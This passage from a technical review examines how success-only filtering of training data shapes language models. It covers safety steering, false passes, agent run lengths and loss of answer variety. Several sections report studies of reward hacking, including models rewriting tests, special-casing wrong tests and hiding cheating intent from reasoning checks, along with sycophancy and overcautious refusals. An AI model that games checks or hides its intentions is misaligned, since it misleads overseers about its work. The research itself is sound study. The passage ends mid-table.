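Steering adds some distance too, because the instruction changes the probabilities of passing answers by different factors. For each prompt, it adds at most ln(1 + V). Each passing answer has a ratio, its probability with the instruction divided by its probability without it, and V is the variance of these ratios over p⁺ divided by the square of their mean. If the instruction makes every passing answer five times as likely, V is zero and steering adds no distance. *ThinkSafe*'s data lie closer to the original model than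 a teacher's whenever steering adds less distance, averaged over the prompts, than the teacher does.

A rare good answer can be mostly lost even when the KL distance is small. On the phishing prompt, the unsteered model refused 19% of the time and wrote a good scene without a usable email 1% of the time. Suppose steering raises refusals to 97.9% and reduces these scenes to 0.1%. The acceptance rate rises from 20% to 98%, and the added KL distance is only 0.046, but the scenes fall from 5% of passing answers to 0.1%.

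As a practical check, the researchers measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability. For one Qwen3 model, the steered data had a perplexity of 1.55, while data from a larger teacher had a perplexity of 7.35. This fits the theory, but refusals that all resemble one another would also have low perplexity.

The analysis does not cover missing prompts. It assumes that every prompt has some chance of a passing answer, and it gives each prompt the same weight under every method.

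The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of coverage either, because the two versions differed in other ways too. The steered version used one answer per prompt instead of five, accepted any safe answer, and trained on refusals that the instruction had shaped. The paper doesn't report how many prompts survived in the unsteered version.

Other results show that the answers matter even when the prompts barely change. *ThinkSafe* took its prompts from *SafeChain*, so a model trained on the original *SafeChain* answers saw nearly the same requests. Training Qwen3-8B on those answers raised its average failure rate to 29.4%, compared with 4.5% after training on the steered answers. That 25-point gap is wider than the gap between steered and unsteered training. Jiang and colleagues had seen a similar effect when they kept their 40,000 prompts and replaced the answers with safe ones from GPT-3.5.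 For one 7-billion-parameter model, safe responses on StrongReject rose to 95%, from 53% with the *SafeChain* answers, but its score on a coding benchmark fell from 39% to 15%.

A developer could separate the two causes by training a third model on steered answers, using only the prompts whose unsteered answers passed the filter. Comparing this model with the unsteered model would show the effect of the answers, and comparing it with the fully steered model would show the effect of prompt coverage.

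Even *ThinkSafe* started from an incomplete list of prompts, because another model's all-five filter had already removed about a fifth of the originals. The near-perfect acceptance rates apply only to the remaining prompts, so an audit should trace prompts back to the earliest list available.

The benefit of steering itself is well supported. Across seven models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, *ThinkSafe* had the lowest average failure rate on six. On the seventh, training on STAR-1, a 1,000-example dataset, gave a lower failure rate (13.6% against 19.1%), but the resulting model refused 12% of harmless prompts, compared with 1.6% for *ThinkSafe*. On the smallest Qwen3 model, *ThinkSafe* also outperformed GRPO, the reinforcement learning method, and took about a seventh of the time. The same classifier filtered the data and graded harmfulness, which could make the results look better than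 they are, but filtering with a different classifier raised the average failure rate for Qwen3-8B only from 4.5% to 5.1%.

Lee and colleagues note that steering may fail on a model with no earlier safety training, since there would be little knowledge to draw out. They tested only single-turn prompts, and they trained the models with LoRA, which adjusts just a small set of added parameters.

### Length limits in agent data

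Success-only filtering removes a larger share of long tasks than short ones from agent datasets, even without a rule about length. If each step has a 2% chance of a mistake that makes the task fail, an agent completes 82% of 10-step tasks but only 36% of 50-step tasks. Many developers also prefer to train on short runs, which cost less and contain fewer detours.

In *RMSWeb*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained smaller models on GPT-5.1's successful runs of tasks on live websites. They kept only runs that had complete records, didn't get stuck in a loop, and took between 3 and 30 effective steps. A task that needs 35 effective steps can never enter such a dataset, however often the agent completes it. The audit should record these runs as successes that the length rule removed, because otherwise the tasks look like ones the agent can't do.

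Difficult tasks also stayed scarce after repeated attempts. More than 1,500 tasks failed in the first round, and by the fifth round only 20.9% of them had two successful runs. Giving the agent written advice based on its previous attempt raised this to 33.6%. Liu and colleagues report that shopping made up 33% of their tasks, travel 21% and government services 15%, but this breakdown alone doesn't show which category lost the most tasks.

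Preferring short runs can help. The same advice cut the average successful run from 16.2 steps to 13.7, and a model trained on the shorter runs needed 13% to 20% fewer steps on the tasks it solved. Its success rate was about the same on two benchmarks and 5 points higher on a third. But both versions used the 30-step limit, so this comparison shows the benefit of removing detours and gives little evidence about the effect of leaving out long tasks. To measure that effect, a developer needs a length label that doesn't depend on the run, such as the number of separate things a task requires. The length of a failed run is a poor guide because the run may stop early or wander for a hundred steps.

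Filtering can also remove longer written answers. Jiang and colleagues found that unsafe responses tend to be longer than safe ones, so a safety filter will usually make the training answers shorter on average. Output limits have the same effect. Tong and colleagues stopped each solution at 2,048 tokens (words or word fragments), so a solution that hadn't reached its final answer by then failed the check even if every line was right.

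### Few safety datasets report acceptance by attack style

Developers of safety datasets rarely publish acceptance rates by attack style. *SafeChain* reports separate counts for adversarial and plain prompts but does not divide them further. Cao and colleagues name the attack methods behind their prompts but give only the final counts.

Their figures show that final counts can be misleading. They applied three automated attack methods to 10,000 harmful and 10,000 benign requests each. Among the harmful prompts in the finished dataset, 3,359 came from PAIR, 3,999 from PAP and only 355 from GPTFuzzer, which generates variations on human-written attack templates. This low count doesn't show that the model usually failed on GPTFuzzer prompts, because for harmful prompts the filter kept only *unsafe* draft answers. The method needs these to teach a model to draft an answer, check it and then withhold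 it if necessary. The shortage probably arose before filtering, since GPTFuzzer was also rare among the adversarial benign prompts, with 424 examples, even though the filter kept safe answers for those. Confirming this would require the number of prompts from each method before filtering.

*UnsafeChain* (Tomar, Nakov and Wang, 2025) compared nine earlier safety-training projects and found that none deliberately selected prompts that consistently draw unsafe answers. The developers of one, STAR-1, started with 530,000 harmful instructions and had 41,000 left after removing duplicates. A model then graded an answer to each on three criteria, and the developers kept only the 2,368 with full marks on all three. They balanced the final 1,000 across eight harm categories and 18 sources. Balancing by category doesn't bring back the hard prompts within each category, because the grading had already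 removed any prompt whose answer didn't get full marks.

A missing attack style matters less if training on other styles carries over to it, and the evidence on that is mixed. Cao and colleagues found that 500 examples worked about as well as all 80,426. A random sample of 500 would contain about five GPTFuzzer prompts. The mathematics results suggest the opposite, since one extra example per hard question did almost nothing. The reason may be that a safety model needs to learn only the habit of checking its answer, whereas a hard problem can require a method the model doesn't know.

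Tomar and colleagues similarly assume that easy prompts teach a model how to reason about safety, and that a strong model can then apply this reasoning to hard prompts by itself, while a weaker model has to see hard prompts in training. If they are right, a lack of hard prompts in a dataset could be harmless for a large model but a serious problem for a small one.

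## Checking what the success criterion let through

A prompt audit depends on the success criterion being right every time, because a prompt counts as covered even if the criterion passed a bad answer. The kept examples therefore need their own check. It should cover the whole trajectory, because the criterion usually tests an outcome, while the model is trained to imitate every step.

Several things could go wrong on the phishing prompt. The classifier might pass a usable email because a character in the novel dictates it aloud (a false pass), or discard a good scene with no usable email because it mentions a bank password (a false rejection). The model might also refuse after reasoning that all crime fiction is forbidden. Even a perfect classifier would keep that trajectory, because it judges only the outcome, but training on it teaches the model that unwanted rule.

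### False passes collect on hard prompts

A small error rate can spoil much of the data on hard prompts, because these have few true successes to outnumber the false ones. Suppose the criterion passes every good answer and also a fraction f of the bad ones. For a prompt with acceptance rate α, the expected share of false passes among the kept answers is

f(1 − α) / (α(1 − f))

The table applies this formula to the invented set of 10,000 prompts, with f = 1% and every passing answer kept.

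| Kind of prompt | α | Examples kept | False passes | Share of kept examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.95 | 28,500 | 15 | 0.05% |
| Disguised | 0.40 | 6,000 | 91 | 1.5% |
| Hard adversarial | 0.02 | 100 | 49 | 49% |

False passes make up only 0.45% of the dataset. Someone who read 200 random examples would find about one, and would probably see no hard prompts. Reading the 100 hard examples would show that half are bad, so it makes sense to group prompts by acceptance rate and check a sample from each group.

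A false-pass rate (f) of 1% is optimistic for safety data. The four checkers in the *SafeChain* tests disagreed with human labels on 12% to 30% of answers, though some of these errors were false rejections. At f = 2%, every kept answer to the hard prompts could be a false pass. Extra attempts don't solve this, because if the model never answers a prompt well, 2,000 attempts at f = 1% still produce about 20 training examples, all of them bad.

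False rejections do the most damage under strict rules. If the criterion wrongly rejects 10% of good answers at random, a prompt that the model always answers well has only a 59% chance of surviving a rule that requires all five answers to pass. When one success is enough, that prompt is almost never removed. Real errors are rarely random, though. A classifier that treats any discussion of self-harm as unsafe would reject every supportive reply, and the rejections would look like model failures in the records. A criterion could also reject only one style of good answer, which would reduce variety. To find such errors, someone has to read a sample of the discarded answers too.

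### How a few false passes led to widespread cheating

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) measured how much harm a few false passes can do. Their task is an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine a set of numbers to reach a target, using each number once. The model receives two files, one for its solution and one containing the test, and it can edit both. It can pass by solving the puzzle, by changing the target to an easier one, or by rewriting the test so that it always succeeds. Passing without solving the puzzle is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a check without doing what the check was meant to measure. The researchers could detect every hack because a program can verify the arithmetic against the original puzzle.

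OpenAI's o4-mini made about 16,000 attempts, and the 15,599 that passed the test were kept. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 190, were hacks. The model sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution, so the false passes came from problems it found hard. In such cases the error rate rises with difficulty, which makes the hard examples even less reliable than the calculation above suggests.

The researchers fine-tuned smaller models on the kept attempts, then trained them further with reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the test. Hacking was close to zero when the reinforcement learning began, so an evaluation straight after fine-tuning would have found almost nothing. In several models, it rose sharply within 100 training steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up hacking 96% of the time, although it did not learn to hack from reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning. Llama 3.1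 8B stayed near zero throughout.

The hacks also influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test. A smaller Qwen model that discovered hacking through reinforcement learning alone left the test intact and changed the target to a number it could reach.

The cheating also carried over to ordinary programming problems. On HumanEval, a standard coding benchmark, the researchers showed the models some of the tests and used another model to detect cheating. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that involved cheating rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The models cheated differently there, by copying expected answers into their code.

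Khalifa and colleagues removed every hack from the fine-tuning data, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the rest, and repeated the same reinforcement learning. Hacking stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, a better result than any other remedy they tried. Warnings in the prompt also suppressed hacking, but the share of puzzles solved fell to about 40% with a mild warning and to zero with a strict one.

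The share of hacks in the training data also mattered. In a separate test with 2,000 examples per dataset, Qwen2.5-3B hacked about 19% of the time when hacks made up 5% of the data, and roughly half the time when they made up 10% or 20%. Removing some of the false passes may therefore help even if a developer can't find them all.

Clean data was enough to protect Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct because that model had learned hacking from the contaminated data. The experiment doesn't show that clean data would stop a model that discovers hacking by itself, as two of the eight models did. Alignment data also can rarely be checked as exactly as arithmetic.

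### Good answers with bad reasoning

Removing every hack from the training data doesn't always stop a model from learning to cheat. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner, 2025), a model cheated more after training only on honest solutions.

GPT-4o-mini received coding problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. A correct program fails the wrong test, so a program can pass every test only by special-casing, for example by returning the wrong value for that test's input.

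1. Generate answers with an added instruction to pass the tests, even if that meant special-casing. With this instruction, the model special-cased 28% of its answers.
2. Sample ten answers to each problem and keep one that a language-model judge considered honest. The researchers also read many of the kept answers and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed. This left 146 examples.
3. Fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on these examples without the added instruction, as if it had written them in response to the plain problem.

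The trained model special-cased significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. It special-cased less when the researchers trained it on the same examples with the instruction left in.

The code in the examples was honest, but the reasoning before it often focused on the tests. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32% and pointed out that one was wrong in 20%. In one kept example, the task was to return the largest of three numbers. The model planned to return the first number in certain cases to satisfy the wrong test, then wrote code that returned the largest. A check of only the code lets this example through, and training on it makes both the plan and the code more likely.

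Training on the honest examples without the instruction produced nearly as much special-casing as ordinary training on hacks alone. That comparison may exaggerate the effect, because the ordinary training kept the instruction. As a reader of the post pointed out, a model trained with the instruction may learn to special-case only when told to.

The result also depended on how often a model special-cased to begin with. The same examples increased special-casing in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which both started with high rates and so probably learned more from the honest endings than from the reasoning. In every model, however, removing the instruction led to more special-casing than keeping it. This held even for models that hadn't written the examples, so quirks of GPT-4o-mini's writing can't fully explain it.

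Another reader suggested that the filter caused the effect by dropping the problems that were easiest to game. On the remaining problems, talking about gaming without doing it might be about as close to gaming as a model could get, so training on those examples would push the model toward gaming. The reader expected that sampling several answers to each problem and keeping one honest answer would at least halve the effect in other models. Azarbal and colleagues replied that they had already sampled ten answers per problem, so many easily gamed problems had stayed in the data.

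The reply weakens the objection but doesn't eliminate it. If a model games a problem in 90% of attempts, there is a 35% chance that all ten attempts are hacks and the problem still disappears from the data. Training on the code without the reasoning would test the explanation more directly. The researchers agreed that this would be valuable but had not done it.

Their finding is compatible with the *Countdown-Code* result. Khalifa and colleagues used the same prompt to collect the solutions and to train on them, and under that condition Azarbal and colleagues also found that honest examples reduced cheating. The problem arose when an instruction shaped the answers but was then left out of the training data. An outcome filter can't remove that instruction's influence, because the influence shows up in the reasoning of answers that pass.

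Developers can also use this influence deliberately. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (2026) reverses the procedure by generating answers under prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then training on them as if they had followed prompts that permit it. Without requiring a better success criterion, this reduced sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and several kinds of gaming, including special-casing code and overwriting evaluation functions.

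Refusal steering in *ThinkSafe* similarly adds an instruction to refuse and removes it before training. In this case the developer wants the instruction's influence to remain, but if the steered reasoning treats any mention of a weapon as proof of bad intent, the model may learn that too. For any dataset built with a temporary instruction, a developer should check the reasoning for traces of the instruction and test the trained model without it.

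### When the highest-scoring answers are the wrong ones

Some pipelines keep only the highest-scoring answer, which can increase a fault if the score favours it. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) gives a condition for when this happens.

Let η(s) be the probability that an answer with score s is misaligned. If η never falls as the score rises, choosing the highest-scoring of k answers gives a misaligned answer at least as often as choosing one at random, and increasing k never lowers the risk. If η never rises with the score, neither choosing the highest-scoring answer nor increasing k raises the risk. Suppose half of a model's answers get a high score, and 30% of those are misaligned, compared with 10% of the low-scoring half. A random answer is misaligned 20% of the time. The highest-scoring of four is misaligned 29% of the time, because it almost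 always comes from the high-scoring half.

To check whether selecting by score will remove misaligned answers, a developer can label a sample of answers before training and compare the rate of misalignment at different scores. If the rate is about the same at every score, selection should make little difference to it.

Africa and Mani then tested seven kinds of consistency training, which teaches a model to agree with itself. Five create training answers, for example by sampling three answers and keeping the one to which the model assigns the highest average probability, or by asking the model to improve its own draft. The other two train the model to respond the same way to different versions of a prompt. Only one method discards answers that fail a check, so this is evidence about selection more broadly, not a direct test of success-only filtering.

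They applied these methods to 108 models that they had deliberately trained to misbehave. Each had one of four faults:

- reward hacking;
- emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, here risky financial advice, leads to bad behaviour on unrelated topics;
- reliance on a spurious correlation, such as predicting a positive restaurant review whenever the text mentions ambience;
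- sycophancy, here agreeing with a user's wrong answer to a mathematics problem.

The table shows the average change in each fault, in percentage points, for the five methods that create training answers. It also includes two comparisons run on four of the five smaller models. In one, each model trained on a single answer to each prompt, with no selection. In the other, a reward model, trained separately to score answers, picked the best of several.

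| Fault | Five consistency methods | No selection | External reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −9.1 | −7.1 | −6.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | −1.8 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +1.2 | +1.7 |
| Sycophancy | +4.2 | −0.7 | +1.5 |

Reward hacking and sycophancy moved in opposite directions. Across all seven methods, reward hacking fell in 63% of runs, but sycophancy fell in only 25%. Africa and Mani suggest that hacks vary from answer to answer and are easily disrupted, whereas sycophantic answers consistently agree and praise. If so, selecting for consistency would reinforce sycophancy.

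Reward hacking dropped almost as much without selection, so selection can't explain the drop. In most cases the misalignment rate also varied by less than 10 percentage points between high and low scores, so the formula predicted only small effects. Africa and Mani conclude that most of the change came from training on self-generated answers, regardless of selection, because these differ from the model's usual outputs.

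Selection is more likely to have affected sycophancy, which rose on average under four of the five methods but not in the comparison without selection. But that comparison always used the model's most probable next word, while most of the other methods sampled at random, which may explain the difference instead. In matching runs, only one method increased sycophancy significantly more than training without selection.

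The external reward model result is the most relevant to ordinary filtering pipelines, which often use a separate model for scoring. Sycophancy failed to fall in 18 of 20 runs with the reward model, but it also failed to fall in 14 of 20 runs without selection, and a gap of that size could easily be chance. The result is a good reason to test for sycophancy after filtering with a reward model, but weak evidence that the reward model caused this. A learned score can also differ from what the developer wants in other ways, as Anthropic's preference-model filter did on honeypot scenarios.

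The results depended heavily on the starting model. Consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, but barely changed it in the version that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. Model size may also matter. In two 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking increased in all ten runs, by an average of 23 points. Africa and Mani treat the 70-billion-parameter results as exploratory because they ran each combination of model and method only once.

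None of these models went through reinforcement learning afterwards. In *Countdown-Code*, hacking was near zero after fine-tuning but surged during reinforcement learning, so a fall in reward hacking at the fine-tuning stage may not last, though nobody has tested this.

### Filtering behaviour as well as outcomes

One response to these errors is to judge how the model reached its result, using a behaviour filter that checks the steps of a trajectory against a list of faults. The clearest comparison with outcome filtering comes from *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, in which Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) taught agents to train other language models. They collected trajectories from stronger models and applied two filters.

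The outcome filter kept a trajectory only if the model the agent had trained improved measurably on its target task. The behaviour filter removed trajectories with known bad habits, such as repeatedly changing the training recipe without examining failures, or using wrong settings that left the trained model unable to end its answers properly. Gao and colleagues also removed trajectories in which they detected cheating.

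They fine-tuned the same 35-billion-parameter model on each version of the data. The score below measures how well each resulting agent trains other models. It is 0 if those models do no better than they did before training and 100 if they match their developers' instruction-tuned versions.

| Filter | Score | Tasks with at least one successful training run |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 30.66 | 12 of 12 |
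| Outcome only | 26.13 | 10 of 12 |
| Both | 53.29 | 12 of 12 |

The model scored 5.80 before any of this training, so either filter alone produced useful data. Using both worked far better, probably because they catch different errors. An agent can follow sensible steps without improving the model, or improve it through a lucky change despite poor working habits.

The comparison has only 12 tasks. Gao and colleagues also give the size of only the doubly filtered dataset, which came from 324 sessions, so differences in the amount of data could account for some of the gap. The result is also about skill at a technical job, and there is no equivalent comparison for alignment data.

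For alignment, a behaviour filter would have to read the model's reasoning as well as its actions. It could then remove the examples in which Azarbal and colleagues' model planned to satisfy a wrong test, or safe refusals that follow from unsafe reasoning. But a filter that removes only trajectories with openly stated bad intentions could favour those that leave such intentions unstated. Khalifa and colleagues point to work by Bowen Baker and others in which a model under strong training pressure kept cheating but hid its intentions by leaving them out of its reasoning. It is safer to judge the actions too, and to keep some reasoning checks out of the filter for use as an independent test.

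Using two filters also reduces coverage, because a trajectory has to pass both. Gao and colleagues' collection included many difficult mathematics tasks, but attempts at them rarely produced a measurable improvement, so the outcome filter removed most of them. The agent trained on data that passed both filters scored 53.29 overall and zero on AIME 2025, the competition mathematics benchmark in the same evaluation.

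## Checking whether the kept answers have become too alike

The kept answers can be nearly the same even when each one is sound in both outcome and reasoning. Someone has to compare them with each other and with the model's unfiltered answers to notice that the novelist's scene is missing from the replies to the phishing prompt.

### How a good kind of answer disappears

With unlimited samples, filtering would not cause this loss, because an approach that accounts for 10% of successes before training would still account for 10% afterwards. Imitation doesn't have to reduce variety either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) shows that supervised fine-tuning can make a model's outputs either more or less varied, depending on the data.

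Real datasets hold only a few answers per prompt. Suppose a developer keeps four successes at random, and one good approach accounts for 10% of successes. The chance that none of the four uses that approach is 0.9⁴, or 66%. The chance is 90% with one kept answer and doesn't fall below 5% until the developer keeps 29.

Random selection tends to preserve an approach's share of the answers across many prompts. If an approach accounts for a tenth of the successes on each of 1,000 prompts and the developer keeps one answer to each, about 100 of the kept answers will use it, and the model can learn it from those. The loss is more serious when an approach suits only a few prompts, or when the procedure repeats. Suppose the model reproduced the four kept answers to each prompt in exactly their proportions, and the next round sampled from that model. As in genetic drift in biology, the chance that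 two successes on the same prompt use different approaches would then fall by a quarter each round, from 18% to about 4% after five rounds.

Ranking reduces variety more because it favours the same kind of answer on every prompt. Suppose 10% of successes use an approach that always produces longer answers. If the developer keeps only the shortest of four successes, that approach survives only when all four use it, which happens about once in 10,000 prompts. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025), which covers image and molecule generators, describes how the number of top-scoring samples kept controls how far selection shifts the data. It adds that removing duplicates may be necessary to preserve variety.

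Even without ranking, a filter shifts the balance between two good kinds of answer if one passes more often. Suppose a model responds to borderline requests with a blunt refusal half the time and careful partial help the other half. Blunt refusals pass 98% of the time and careful help passes 70%. After one round, the split is 58 to 42 in favor of refusals. Each further round multiplies the odds of a refusal by 1.4, so after five rounds the split is 84 to 16. The overall pass rate climbs from 84% to 94% over those rounds, so a developer who watched only the pass rate would see steady improvement.

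The calculation assumes that the two pass rates stay fixed. If the model learned exactly which careful answers pass, all its answers would pass after one round and the split would stay at 58 to 42. The drift continues only if the model learns how often to use each style without learning to avoid the failures within each style. That could happen if the judge's verdicts are partly random, or if the difference between a passing and a failing answer is too subtle for the model to learn.

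### Experiments with repeated rounds

The early experiments on repeated self-training come from mathematics and coding. Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on their own correct answers over repeated rounds. On GSM8K, Mistral-7B's pass@1 rose from 61.8% to 68.9%. The researchers also sampled 50 answers to each problem and measured variety in wording, meaning and equations. All three measures fell over the rounds, for both correct and wrong answers. The models trained on GSM8K also got worse at algebra problems from the harder MATH dataset. The first-round model could already solve nearly all of the newly solved problems when it had 64 attempts.

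*B-STaR* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tracked similar measures over nine rounds. The table gives the paper's MATH results for Mistral-7B. "Online" training starts new rounds more often than "iterative" training.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@32 | At least four different correct answers in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original solutions only | 17.0% | 60.8% | 31.2% |
| Answer-key filter, iterative | 24.2% | 63.4% | 38.2% |
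| Answer-key filter, online | 23.0% | 57.2% | 38.2% |
| Answer key plus a model that scores each step, online | 23.2% | 62.6% | 39.2% |
| *B-STaR* | 27.8% | 67.2% | 42.2% |

The online answer-key filter raised pass@1 by 6 points but lowered pass@32 by 3.6. The model solved more of the problems several times, but it also failed completely on more of them. The share of distinct equations in its correct answers also dropped sharply. Scoring each step prevented most of this, and the iterative version of the same answer-key filter never lowered pass@32, so the loss isn't inevitable. *B-STaR* adjusts the randomness of sampling and the score an answer needs to be kept every round, aiming for enough different correct answers to each problem. It started with low randomness and raised it as the model improved.

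Lost variety may not be the main reason that repeated rounds of self-training stop helping. Ding, Xi and colleagues found that most of the gain came in the first round and that progress stopped after the third (*Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, 2024). The models' own solutions were shorter and more predictable than the original ones, but they also covered fewer hard problems, which the researchers consider the main cause of the stall.

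Training a model on its own outputs can make its answers more alike even without a filter, and filtering can reduce this effect. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) reports Self-BLEU, a measure of how much a model's outputs overlap in wording. It rose from 0.32 to 0.64 when the model trained on its own unfiltered outputs, but only to about 0.40 when a filter kept the correct ones.

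*MusaCoder* (2026), which describes a model that writes code for graphics processors, reports that ordinary rejection-sampling fine-tuning made the model rely on a few common templates. The next stage, reinforcement learning, needs varied attempts to learn from, so the developers switched to a filter designed to preserve variety.

### The dispute over pass@k

Researchers have studied narrowing most closely in reinforcement learning, which also learns from failures but, like filtering, depends on the successes the model happens to sample. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark,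 a 32-billion-parameter original model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In a separate run, the success rate on the training problems with one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, but adds no new solutions and loses some old ones. Sampling the trained model more randomly, so that its answers were as varied as the original model's, closed only part of the performance gap between the two. Training on a stronger model's solutions raised performance however many attempts the model was given.

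One objection is that a model with hundreds of attempts will sometimes reach the right answer by luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reproduces the crossover, but the models trained with reinforcement learning did better when another model also checked the reasoning. Yue and colleagues had checked by hand for lucky answers on the hardest GSM8K problems that each model solved. They found at least one sound solution to 24 of the original model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. These samples are small, but the crossover also appeared in coding, where a guess rarely passes every test. Luck probably explains some of the original models' advantage on mathematics but little of it on code.

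In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) accept that pass@k falls but dispute what this means. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for 20 passes over the same problems, with eight attempts at each. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

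The researchers explain this with a problem that the model solves once in eight attempts. If its true success rate is about one in eight, 256 attempts will almost certainly include a success, so more training on that problem can't improve pass@256. The training still concentrates the model on its most common solutions and makes rarer ones less likely. During training, the model became able to solve some problems that it had originally failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number that it had originally solved. When the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. Success-only filtering can't do the same because it discards those problems.

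Other work also reports new abilities under particular conditions. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) raised both pass@1 and pass@256 by adding a teacher's guidance on problems near or beyond the model's limit. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) describes spatial tasks that models learned even though sampling the original models yielded effectively no valid solutions. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that early training narrows a model and prolonged training widens it, so both sides are right about different periods. That fits poorly with Chen and colleagues' run, in which the later passes caused the damage.

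For ordinary training, later evidence mostly supports Yue and colleagues. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 released models with the versions they started from. Where the length limit was tight, most of the change came from whether the model finished its answer within the limit. Where there was enough room, most of it came from answering correctly more often. Problems that the original model got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points. Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and only 3.5% of those successes held up. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 problems that a small model got right only after training, and the original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Longer training in the same study did modestly improve reasoning.

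*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) offers a reason for the pattern. In a controlled setting, a model learned a new action only after that action had succeeded in enough groups of attempts, and the researchers could compute before training how many groups that would take.

Ordinary reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already sometimes do, and long runs can make it lose rare solutions. New abilities are more likely when training concentrates on unsolved problems or uses outside help. Yue and colleagues and Yang compared models only up to 32 billion parameters, so their findings may not apply to the much larger training runs at leading AI companies.

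### Measuring variety separately from accuracy

Pass@k depends only on how often a model succeeds. A model that answers every harmful request with the same refusal has a perfect safety score at every k, so refusals could lose all their variety without any change in the score.

In *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) compare two ways of training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,500 arithmetic problems. One was success-only filtering that kept the shortest correct answer out of eight, and the other was GRPO, a reinforcement learning method.

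| | Filtering | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 57.1% | 63.4% |
| pass@8 | 91.0% | 91.4% |
| pass@32 | 97.2% | 96.9% |
| Share of three-word sequences that are unique, correct solutions only | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Change in different final answers per problem since the start | +0.56 | −1.30 |

The models look the same at 8 and 32 attempts, but the filtered model's correct solutions are more varied, even though keeping the shortest answer should reduce variety. The evidence that filtering increases variety is weak. Each problem has one right answer, so a model that makes more mistakes also gives more different answers, and the filtered model had become slightly less accurate than the original. Comparing only correct solutions avoids this problem, but that comparison includes no figure for the original model. The training was also short, a single pass over the problems.

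On difficult MATH problems, the filtered model scored 3 to 3.5 points below the original model with up to four attempts. GRPO beat filtering there at one and two attempts, but only because its score had dropped less. It did not significantly improve on the original. Comparing the two trained models only with each other would have hidden this lack of improvement.

The share of lost variety that comes from removing mistakes depends on the task. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 16 answers per prompt from a family of 7-billion-parameter models at each stage of training. In mathematics, 57% to 64% of the loss in variety remained when they compared only correct answers. On one coding benchmark, less than 10% remained, so almost all of that loss came from removing errors.

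The choice of measure can reverse the result. In story writing, models learned during training to tell similar stories in different words, so a score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while a score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

Karouzos and colleagues also found that variety is lost earlier when the training data comes from narrow sources. Fine-tuning on the outputs of two teacher models removed 62% of the variety in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks. Further fine-tuning on data from more sources reduced the loss to 38%, but after later training stages the loss was 66% with more sources and 62% with two teachers. On conversations about contested topics, the model with two teachers ended up with 78% less variety than the original model. Its data came from other models, not from filtering its own answers, so this result shows that narrow data can reduce variety on value-laden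 questions, but not that a success filter would produce such data.

None of the repeated-round experiments above used alignment data, so the claim that repeated filtering narrows a model's safe answers is an inference from mathematics and code. Losing one of several correct solutions to a maths problem may do little harm, because the others give the user the same answer. The same loss could do more harm among safe answers, because a refusal and careful partial help give the user very different things.

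### Refusals that all sound the same

*Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) provides direct evidence of what very uniform refusals look like in a trained model. It examines a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that other researchers had trained to answer adversarial prompts with template refusals. It compares that model with the original and with a version trained using the paper's own method, ASD. ASD trains the model to respond to an attack with the same word probabilities it would have given the plain request, so there is no fixed refusal to copy. The table's first two columns describe 100,000 replies to plain harmful requests, and the last two describe replies to 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

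| Model | Different replies | Most common reply | Flat refusals | Indirect refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99,699 | 0.03% | 3 | 37 |
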